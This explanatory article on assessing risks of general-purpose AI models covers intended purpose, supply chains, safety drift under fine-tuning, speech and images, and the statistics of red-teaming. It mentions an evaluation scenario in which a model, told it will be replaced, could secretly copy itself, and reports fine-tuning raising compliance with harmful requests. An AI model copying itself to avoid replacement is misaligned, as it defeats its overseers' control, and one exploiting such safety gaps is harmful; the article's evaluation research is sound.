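# Risk assessment of general-purpose AI models

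## What a risk-based approach is and what makes a model general-purpose

Risk assessment of a general-purpose AI model means finding out what harm the model may do, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and whether it is acceptable. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many distinct tasks and that other organisations can build into many products. The main kinds are large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and are trained mainly on it, and multimodal foundation models (MFMs), which take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Governments and companies often handle risky products through a risk-based approach, in which duties and checks are heavier where the likely harm is greater. This approach developed around products and industries with known uses, but a general-purpose model has no single use.

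### Risk and the assessment cycle

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, defines risk in its glossary as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. A wet floor, for example, is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many people cross it and how badly they fall. If both probability and severity can be quantified, an assessor can multiply them, but very different risks can have the same product. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $10, though few households would treat them alike. Some assessors therefore use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other.

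Regulators adopted the risk-based approach partly because they had too few staff and too little time. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s and to complaints there of over-regulation. Drawing on the governance scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry says such a regulator has to identify who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie those categories to institutions and resources. In EU meat inspection, for example, the risk is to public health, and inspectors measure it by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella* and examine suspect animals or carcasses further. Fry also finds that the term does not refer to an agreed set of practices, and that food regulators in different countries measure risk differently even under the same EU rules. A company's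 claim to follow a "risk-based approach" therefore means little until the company has said who is at risk and how much risk it will tolerate.

Risk assessment for a single product is a cycle. An example is an ear thermometer that a company sells to parents for checking a child's fever at home.

1. Identify the hazards. The thermometer may read too low, so that parents wait when they should call a doctor. It may read too high and send a healthy child to hospital. A toddler may swallow the battery.
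2. Analyse each one. The company compares the thermometer with a reference instrument across the range of human body temperatures, and looks for injury records on swallowed batteries.
3. Judge whether each risk is acceptable, against criteria that the company fixed beforehand.
4. Reduce the risks that are not. A screw on the battery door helps with the toddler. Whatever risk remains after such controls is the residual risk, and somebody has to judge that as well.
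5. Review. Complaints, accidents and design changes send the assessor back to the beginning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same loop for AI and centres it on governance, the arrangements that make the other parts work.

Measurement alone cannot settle what is acceptable. How many missed fevers a company may tolerate is a value judgement, and Fry objects that in AI policy such judgements tend to repeat prevailing views about whose interests matter and to leave out marginalised groups. Fry's more fundamental objection, which also draws on Black, is that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate how probable or how serious the bad outcomes are. This objection has little force against the thermometer, since the company can measure the errors. Its force against an LLM depends on what the assessor can hold fixed.

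### What the intended purpose does

The assessor can treat much about the thermometer as fixed because it has an intended purpose, which is the use for which a company supplies a product and against which the product is usually judged under product-safety law. From the purpose "checking a child's fever at home", the assessor can infer that the users are parents without medical training, who may be half asleep, and that they will use the thermometer in a bedroom. The harms will mostly come from missing a fever or seeing one that isn't there. The assessor can also ignore unrelated uses, such as taking an animal's temperature.

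The EU's Medical Device Regulation builds this into the weighing of benefit against risk. According to the definition quoted in the glossary of the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the weighing concerns the device "when used in accordance with the intended purpose given by the manufacturer". The manufacturer must also consider misuse that it could reasonably foresee. For example, a parent may push the probe into a newborn's ear, which is too narrow for it, or leave off the hygienic cover. Misuse of this kind stays close to the intended purpose, so an assessor who starts from that purpose can complete the list of what might go wrong.

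### A model for one task and a model for many

Many AI models are also task-specific, meaning they do one job. A typical example is a credit scorer, which takes in a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, and gives out a single number, the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Its developer trains it on past loans with known outcomes.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which uses a holdout set of cases that the developer kept out of training. Suppose the lender holds back 10,000 old loans, of which 500 went bad, and the model flags 400 of those 500, or 80 per cent. The lender can also work out this figure separately for men and women, or for each district. Wang and colleagues explain that such a test works because the target is obvious,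 the inputs have a boundary, and another evaluator with the same data can reproduce the result. Even in credit scoring, though, some of the right answers are missing, because a lender does not learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

An LLM accepts almost any text and produces more text. Users can ask it for a bedtime story, a contract clause or a fix to a computer program, and there is no right answer to check the story against. An MFM can also work with images and audio, so a user can give it a photograph of a rash or a recording of a meeting and ask for a description, a summary or a new picture.

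The more varied a model's uses, the more varied its possible harms. Credit scoring, hiring and tenant screening all support decisions about people, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, they raise much the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. But a bedtime story may be unsuitable for a child, a contract clause may rely on invented law or reveal a client's secrets, and a program may contain security holes.

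### How one set of weights does unrelated jobs

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer's software sets those numbers from an enormous body of data. For an LLM the exercise is to predict text. The software hides the next word, the model gives a probability to every candidate, and the software adjusts the weights so that the true word would have scored higher. For a text of words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, training lowers this sum:

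L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …]

Here p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) is the probability the model gave to the third word after seeing the first two. A word given a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a word given one in a hundred adds about 4.6. (In practice the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words.) Researchers call this self-supervised training because the answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label them. Image models are trained on a different task that follows the same principle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

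No term in the sum represents a task, a user or a purpose. But a model cannot predict the next word of a French novel, a tax guide and a computer program at all well unless its weights capture a good deal about French, tax and programming. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's generality to this internal representation, which is useful for tasks that nobody trained the model to do. They leave open whether it represents meaning, and an assessor can too.

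Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A company might continue training a model on radiological images, or a developer might use people's ratings of answers to make the model give good answers more often. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights that pretraining produced. It can take very little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with leading models. People can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and without the developer's knowledge.

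Prompting sets a model's task after training, without changing its weights. A prompt is the input that a model processes to generate its output, and it usually contains both an instruction and the material to work on. An LLM computes the probability of each word from all the words before it, so "Translate into French" at the top of a page makes French words likely, and "Find the error in this program" makes a diagnosis likely.

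The border between task-specific and general-purpose models is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead call a model general-purpose if its developer trained it for no particular task beyond the self-supervised one, and they still call it general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it to make predictions. Their test is probably more useful to an assessor, because a bank that fine-tunes an LLM to score loan applicants has chosen a single use but has not necessarily removed the model's other abilities.

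### Who can see and change what

Most people use AI models only as part of a product, which combines a model with instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and filters. EU law calls this combination an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

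Several organisations may be involved between the training data and the person affected by an output. Suppose a newspaper group sells its archive as training data to a developer, the organisation that trains the model. A software company uses the model to make a tool that summarises loan applications. That company is the builder, an organisation that makes a product or service with someone else's model. A bank deploys the tool, and a loan officer reads the summary before deciding whether to give the applicant a loan.

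| Who | What they can usually see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier (the newspaper group) | Its own records and how it gathered them | What it hands over, and how well it documents it |
| Developer | The training data, the weights and its own test results | The data, the training, the model's built-in safeguards and the terms of release |
| Builder (the software company) | The developer's documentation, the model's outputs and the rest of its own product | The choice of model, the instructions, tools and filters, and sometimes the weights, through fine-tuning |
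| Deploying organisation (the bank) | Its staff, its customers, their complaints and the decisions it makes | Who uses the tool, for which decisions and with what human check |
| Affected person (the applicant) | The decision, and not always that AI had a part in it | Very little, beyond a complaint or an appeal |

One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. How the developer releases the model also affects how much of its use the developer can see. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it may be able to monitor use. If it publishes the weights for download, other people can run the model without being monitored, and the developer cannot recall it.

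The chain is short for a credit scorer. Its developer and the lender often work on it together, and Wang and colleagues argue that both can know or foresee the possible harms. Suppose instead that the loan summariser tends to leave out qualifications that applicants earned abroad. The applicant sees a refusal. The bank might notice a pattern in its refusals if it looks for one, but it has no access to the training data that may have caused the pattern. The developer has that data but may not know that a bank uses its model to summarise loan files. A risk assessment therefore needs both the developer, which is well placed to study how often the model drops such details, and the bank, which is well placed to say how the omissions affect applicants.

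The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fragmented information sharing among developers, deployers and infrastructure providers as a difficulty for policymakers, though it acknowledges that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Wang and colleagues add that once someone fine-tunes a model and builds it into a larger product, nobody can cleanly separate the product into its original parts to decide who is responsible for what. They do not think this excuses the developer, which still controls the core components and the model it releases.

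### The question that Australia put to the public

In June 2023 the Australian government opened a consultation on *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a discussion paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The paper posed 20 questions, according to *Mind the Gap*, a briefing by the law firm Cornwalls. The consultation drew more than 500 submissions, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2023) found that they differed even on how to define large language models (LLMs) and multimodal foundation models (MFMs). The government then planned an expert advisory body on further guardrails, according to its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*.

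The discussion paper included a draft framework that followed the EU's pattern, in which duties increase with risk. *Calculated risk*, a briefing by another law firm, Corrs Chambers Westgarth, gives the levels as low risk, for limited, reversible or brief impacts; medium risk, for ongoing impacts that are difficult to reverse; and high risk, for impacts that are systemic, irreversible or perpetual. These descriptions grade severity but not likelihood, and they assume that the model has a particular use. An LLM that writes bedtime stories would seem to belong near the bottom, and the same LLM in a loan summariser would seem to belong much higher. Before anyone has built anything with the model, it has no obvious level. RIMPA's *Supporting responsible AI*, which went to members of an association of information managers, gives the consultation's second-to-last question as "How might a risk-based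 approach apply to general purpose AI systems", with LLMs and MFMs as the examples.

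## Why the full range of a model's uses is hard to assess

The levels in the Australian draft framework describe the effects of particular uses of AI, so an LLM has no obvious level. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had the same gap because it sorted AI systems largely by intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model without an intended purpose, in June 2020. Late in the process, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to a text built around end uses.

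An assessor who tried to list everything people might do with an LLM, and to assess each use as a separate product, would face several difficulties, and more work would help with only some of them. Even a model with ten uses would take a lot of work to assess this way.

### What an evaluation loses without a set task

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model lacks the clear target, bounded scope and reproducible results that made the credit scorer easy to test.

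A developer trains an LLM to predict text, but hardly anyone uses it for that, so evaluators have no obvious task to test. They instead choose properties such as reasoning, language understanding or bias, and write questions to test for them, often multiple-choice or yes-or-no. A standard set of such questions with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Wang and colleagues consider the link between measured capabilities and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous". A model that picks the right option in a law exam may still leave a break clause out of a lease, and a law firm cannot tell from the exam score how often this will happen.

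Without a defined task, an evaluator cannot say which inputs the model will receive or who will act on its outputs. Wang and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for an evaluation that leaves out the people and institutions around an AI system. They think anyone who evaluates a general-purpose model by itself will largely fall into this trap, because the surroundings differ with each use. Their example is California's Senate Bill 1047, vetoed by the governor, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. In their view, the answer depends on users, builders and organisational routines that a test of the model leaves out. This criticism is weaker for some harms. If a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, an assessor needs to know very little about the surroundings to call that a hazard.

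Two evaluators who put the same questions to the same model version with the same settings should get similar scores, but small differences in procedure can change the scores considerably. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) varied trivial details of how they fine-tuned and tested LLMs, and were surprised by how much the safety benchmark results varied. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about what both would describe as the same model.

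### How the situations multiply

Suppose the assessor draws up a list anyway and keeps it short. It has 20 uses, 10 groups of users and 50 languages. It has 4 combinations of media: text alone, text with images, text with sound, and all three together. It also has 5 product configurations, such as a plain chat window, a version with web search and a version that can send email. The number of distinct situations is

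20 × 10 × 50 × 4 × 5 = 200,000

for one version of one model. The credit scorer, with one use, one language, one kind of input and one configuration, has 10 situations on the same count, one for each group of applicants.

The figures are illustrative, but 20 uses is, if anything, too few. OpenAI sorts the messages people send to ChatGPT into 53 categories, and over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) distinguishes 165 activities for work alone. Anthropic found more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service for its Claude models. With 3,000 uses instead of 20, there would be 30 million situations to test. Each would also need many tests, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

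An assessor may not need to check all 200,000 situations. Many of them rarely occur, and many resemble each other. More importantly, the assessor has to multiply the lists together only if the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. If writing in Swahili raised the error rate by the same amount in every use, for every user and in every product, the assessor could measure that effect once and add it on. If every factor worked this way, checking each item on each list separately would take 20 + 10 + 50 + 4 + 5 = 89 checks, which a large developer could manage. The difficulty therefore depends on how often a model's behaviour in a combination differs from what separate checks would predict. Recent experiments on users, modified models and speech suggest that it often does.

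### The same answer for different people

Advice to eat nothing until noon is harmless for most healthy adults but may be dangerous for someone who injects insulin. An assessor who reads only the advice cannot tell whether it is safe for the person who received it.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters. They used Reddit posts to write questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, six for each of eight themes such as debt management and home ownership. They put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models at the time. They also recruited people with a postgraduate degree and professional experience in healthcare or financial advice, who invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that compounded each other,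 such as low income, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of harm and the safeguards in the answer. It rated each answer once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given.

Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and in both subjects. For clients of low vulnerability they scored 5 to 6, so the generic score was slightly too low. For clients of medium vulnerability, the profile lowered the score for health advice by about a point but barely changed the score for financial advice, so the effect of vulnerability depended on the subject. An assessor who measured that effect on financial advice and added it to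 the generic health score would have rated the health advice as safer than it was.

Real users might supply the missing facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues tested the effect of adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and the other used those that regular LLM users said they would be most likely to mention. The results did not differ significantly between versions, partly because the two groups picked much the same facts. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, which left a gap of about a point.

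The size of these gaps is uncertain. Nobody checked the AI judge against human experts, and Kempermann and colleagues warn that the numbers depend on which judge is used and how it is instructed. The study used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability within a theme, and every exchange was a single question and answer. A real adviser, or a chatbot with memory, may learn more over the course of a conversation. The direction of the effect is more credible because it appeared in all six combinations of model and subject and matches what doctors would expect. The researchers also concede that a comprehensive evaluation across users and scenarios may be intractable.

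### Changes after the assessment

People who build on a general-purpose model may fine-tune it, give it standing instructions and connect it to tools. Each of these steps can change the behaviour that the developer measured.

According to Fraser and colleagues, it is known that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even if the new examples contain nothing harmful, but they think most well-intentioned developers who fine-tune a model are unaware of this. For example, a bank that fine-tunes an LLM on its mortgage letters has no obvious reason to check whether the model still refuses to help with fraud.

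*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, measures the effect. The researchers fine-tuned several models on harmless data in different languages, with a single pass through the data, and then used the SORRY-Bench benchmark to test how often the models complied with harmful requests. For Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small model from Google, compliance rose sharply after fine-tuning in every language except Irish, and frequently doubled. This model is far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the doubling can't be assumed to apply to them. Other models in the study reacted differently. This is another case of interaction, since the effect of fine-tuning depended on the combination of model, training language and test language.

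Tools raise a different problem, because they let a model act as well as answer. An AI agent is an LLM inside software, often called a scaffold, that feeds it information and carries out its commands over many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise assessments that describe a situation to an LLM and ask what it would do. In one of their examples, the evaluator tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. An agent would instead find the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and could do whatever its computer access allowed rather than choose between yes and no. Its actions would also change what it saw next, and its internal processing would differ from that of a model answering one question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum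 and Young accept that whether the answers predict the actions is still an open empirical question. Until it is settled, assessors have little reason to treat a good questionnaire score as evidence about an agent. Running the agent itself in a realistic setting gives better evidence, though only about an agent with those tools.

People also use the same model differently depending on the product. In its June Economic Index report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary chat and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks, with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. When people wrote a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Across tasks, the difference in delegation between the products was somewhat smaller but still present when Anthropic compared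 only conversations with its Sonnet models. An assessor who assumed that a person would read and correct each draft would therefore be mostly wrong about Claude Code, though right about chat and Cowork.

### What images and sound add

When a model accepts images as well as text, a request can be harmful even if its text and image each look harmless. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a harmless sentence next to a picture with cues of self-harm; together they express an intention to self-harm. Checking the text and the image separately would miss that intention. An assessor who has found 1,000 sentences and 1,000 pictures acceptable on their own still has a million pairs to check.

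Even where text and image add up to a request that could have come as text, the model may handle it worse. *CSR-Bench* (2026) compared equivalent requests in both forms and found the models consistently less safe with text and image together. The safety score fell by 8.9 points for one open model, LLaVA1.5-7B, and by 13.8 for another, Ovis2.5-9B. (The scores for text alone were not good either.)

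Speech provides a clearer case of safety behaviour that held for text and then failed. For *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a distressed account of about 120 words by someone who had been hit on the head in a fight and did not say how serious the injury was. British clinical guidance recommends medical advice after such an injury. In July 2026 they gave the account to four assistants, 30 times in each form, typed and recorded. All four assistants advised seeking medical care every time the account was typed. Given the recordings, the voice versions of the same assistants did so less often: 25 times for Claude, 25 for Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok.

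Spoken answers tend to be shorter, but this does not fully explain the missing advice, because GPT's spoken answers were about as long as its written ones and still left it out in 9 of 30 cases. Sound alone does not explain the pattern either. Lee and colleagues also sent the recordings through the providers' APIs, the interfaces developers use to connect a model to their own software. (Claude's API did not accept audio, so it received a transcript with measurements of the voice.) Through the APIs, all four models recommended medical care every time, but none of the 120 answers asked whether the user was safe, which all four models asked at least some of the time in the voice apps.

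This is a small study with one scenario in one language. The apps and the APIs ran different versions of the models, and the GPT answers in the apps came from an interface meant for work tasks, so the study cannot show what caused the failures. But an assessor who had tested only the typed versions would have given a perfect score to four assistants that did worse when spoken to.

Some requests are risky only because of something audible, such as a child's voice. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a child's voice to make requests that would be fine from an adult, such as asking how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time, while Gemini-3-Pro took the child into account in 39.5 per cent of its answers. The best text model, given the requests in writing with a note that the speaker was a child, responded appropriately 92.5 per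 cent of the time. These are different models, so sound may not account for the whole gap. But the leading speech models could usually identify such cues when asked about them directly, which suggests that they often detected the cue and failed to act on it.

The effect of sound on a model's safety depends on the model and the kind of risk, so an assessor cannot reliably estimate it from text results or correct for it by a fixed margin. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and the Gemini models refused more often in speech. Yet Gemini-3-Pro disclosed or repeated credentials such as account numbers in 23.9 per cent of typed cases and 77.7 per cent of clearly spoken ones. *RedVox* (2026), which tested other models and languages, found speech the least safe kind of input overall. For most of the open models it tested,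 adding silence or noise to a typed harmful request produced more unsafe answers.

### Whether the commonest uses are enough

Assessing all 200,000 situations may be unnecessary if people spend most of their time in a few of them, and usage data gives this some support. According to OpenAI's October 2026 figures, practical advice makes up 28.1 per cent of ChatGPT requests and writing 21 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts the search for information at about one message in five. Together, these three categories cover roughly 70 per cent of consumer use. The figures leave out much business and technical use because the data excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex (OpenAI, 2026, *Signals individual data*).

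Use looks less concentrated when the categories are narrower. "Practical advice" can include both a question about removing a wine stain and a question about chest pain, and no assessor could treat them as one use. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted use into much narrower tasks and found that the ten most common made up 19 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. In its API traffic, the ten most common tasks made up 33 per cent. An assessor who fully covered the top ten tasks in each would therefore have missed about four-fifths of the chat conversations and two-thirds of the API traffic.

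The mix of uses also changes over time. Writing was 34 per cent of ChatGPT requests in July 2024, and a list of priorities from that summer would now be out of date. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the fastest-growing use was making, analysing and finding images and other media, which made up 7.8 per cent of messages. Use varies within the week too. On Claude, personal use rises from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when Anthropic sees more requests for emotional support, medical information and investment advice.

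A bigger problem for the objection is that risk depends on severity as well as frequency. Suppose the common uses make up 70 per cent of conversations and some rare use makes up one in 100,000, and a conversation of either kind is equally likely to go wrong. If the harm from the rare use is a million times as severe, its weight in the total risk is 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10, against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for all the common uses together. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would most likely contain no example of the rare use. A rare use can also involve many people. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI, so if one user in a million uses it for a particular purpose, about 1,000 people do.

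Usage data is still a good guide to which uses to assess first, partly because some common uses carry high stakes. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers in the United States, found that health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. But assessors can learn little from usage data about which unusual uses could be disastrous, and a developer that publishes its model's weights for download may have no such data.

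### Electricity, chemicals and computers

Another objection is that society already regulates technologies with countless uses. Nobody has listed every use of electricity, but suppliers keep its voltage and frequency within set limits, and hair dryer manufacturers test their own products. Under a similar approach to AI, model developers would be responsible for some properties of the model, and those who build products with it would be responsible for the products.

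That division of labour also suits LLMs, but it works for electricity because the supply has a short specification. A designer who knows the supply's voltage and frequency knows nearly everything about it that matters for the appliance, and the supply stays much the same whatever people plug in. No comparable list exists for an LLM. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, for example, a builder who relied on the perfect score for typed requests would have been wrong about the voice product.

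Chemicals are a closer comparison, because their makers can measure some hazards without knowing the customer. A solvent's flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite, is the same in a paint factory and a dry cleaner's. A developer can reasonably test for some properties of a model in the same way, such as whether it can give working instructions for making a poison, before anyone has built a product with it. The comparison is weaker when customers alter the model. Chemists can usually estimate or measure how dilution changes a solvent, but nobody can yet calculate how training a model on a few thousand mortgage letters will change which requests it refuses, so someone has to test the model again after the change.

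Computers are the products most like general-purpose models, since a laptop will run any program. Wang and colleagues note that the law is generally reluctant to hold the makers of such products liable for what people do with them. Telephone and computer makers are not liable for crimes organised by telephone or harm planned on a laptop, because liability usually requires that the harm was foreseeable. A model's developer could claim the same protection, and for many uses the claim would be reasonable. It is less convincing when the output itself is harmful. An LLM can compose a dangerous recipe that a laptop would only display, and the LLM's developer chose the training that made this possible.

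American product liability law also has a component parts doctrine, which makes a supplier liable if the part itself is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in building it in. A court can apply this to a faulty brake cable because the cable is still recognisable inside the bicycle. Wang and colleagues expect that, for a fine-tuned model, courts would have to examine in detail what the builder changed and how the change led to the harm, which would make cases longer and more expensive. This is one of their reasons for wanting regulators to look mainly at uses and consequences.

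## What a limited number of tests can show

A developer can test only some of the 200,000 situations, and must then decide what the results support. Suppose it tests 3,000 times for one kind of failure, such as disclosing a customer's account number, and never sees it. The model may never fail in this way, or it may fail so rarely that 3,000 tests were too few to reveal it. The results still put an upper limit on the plausible failure rate.

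### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown probability of a failure in one test. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on another, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a high p would need a lot of luck to pass them all. Statisticians usually rule out every value of p at which that luck would have a chance below 5 per cent. The highest value that remains is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it satisfies

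(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a product with 10 million uses a day, it gives these limits:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
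|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the tests do not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

Public safety benchmarks are too small to rule out rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174, at 95 per cent confidence. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass all of them 81 per cent of the time. The same benchmarks are large enough for common failures, since 299 tests without a failure can rule out a rate of 1 in 100 at the same confidence.

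An assessor can apply the rule to a developer's results only if the developer reports the number of tests and the number of failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0 per cent, without the number of tests or the rounding rule, does not establish that there were no failures. If a developer rounds to one decimal place, "0.0 per cent" could mean any rate below 1 in 2,000. In a preliminary review of nine documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both exact numbers.

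### Independent tests and real use

Test prompts often come in families written from the same template, so their results are not independent. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too, so the second test adds little. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 tests then count as about 880 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but a positive correlation certainly raises the bound.

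The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Before release, there is no real use to sample. After release, privacy obligations may stop the developer from reading conversations, the mix of uses changes, and attackers alter their requests when the old ones stop working. Finding no failures on prompts unlike those of real users puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless the assessor has an argument linking the two.

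Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This is not surprising, since the benchmarks consist of attacks and most people's questions are not attacks. The comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which matters more for the gravest harms.

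A test made up of attacks can be more efficient than a random sample. Assume that one real request in 1,000 is an attack of the kind in AdvBench, and that only such attacks cause the failure. A perfect score on 520 independent attack prompts would then put an upper bound of about 1 in 174,000 on the failure rate across all requests. But the assessor has to justify both assumptions, and the second is false for any harm that begins with an innocent question.

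### Finding a failure and estimating how common it is

In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for inputs that make a model fail. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) distinguishes the discovery of a failure from its prevalence, which is how often it occurs. If a red team succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, this does not mean that 40 per cent of users will receive harmful answers, because the team chose prompts it thought likely to work. The success rate for other attackers may also differ, since it depends on their knowledge, strategy and patience.

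To estimate how common a failure is, an assessor has to define the population of uses, explain how the tests sample it, and count the tests as well as the failures. They also have to estimate how often users encounter the situation being tested and account for similarities between tests. Red teams usually meet few of these conditions when they report a success rate, and they don't need to meet them to find a failure.

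A red team that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur argues that the value of such a result depends on how well the team can tell an unsafe model from an acceptable one. Suppose the team finds a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. The chance that it finds nothing is then 10 per cent for an unsafe model and 90 per cent for an acceptable one, so finding nothing cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models failed once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 tests without a failure to cut the odds as much. But if the team also finds a failure in 85 per cent of acceptable models, finding nothing cuts the odds by only a third.

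A developer can partly measure how well a red team finds a fault by having the same team test a model known to have it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. An assessor should ask for that figure and should count a whole campaign as one trial, because 100 prompts that each build on the last answer are not 100 independent tests.

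### Forecasting failures too rare to count

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. A model's answers vary, so a prompt it nearly always refuses may still occasionally get a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a given harmful output. When that output was a particular piece of text, they could compute the chance from the model's word probabilities without waiting for the text to appear. They found that the highest elicitation probability among the prompts rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

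Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent at least 10⁻⁴. Between the best prompt in 100 and the best in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by another third, to about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 prompts would then work about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the best prompt in the test. The researchers fitted a straight line to −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the number of prompts, using the ten highest values in the test.

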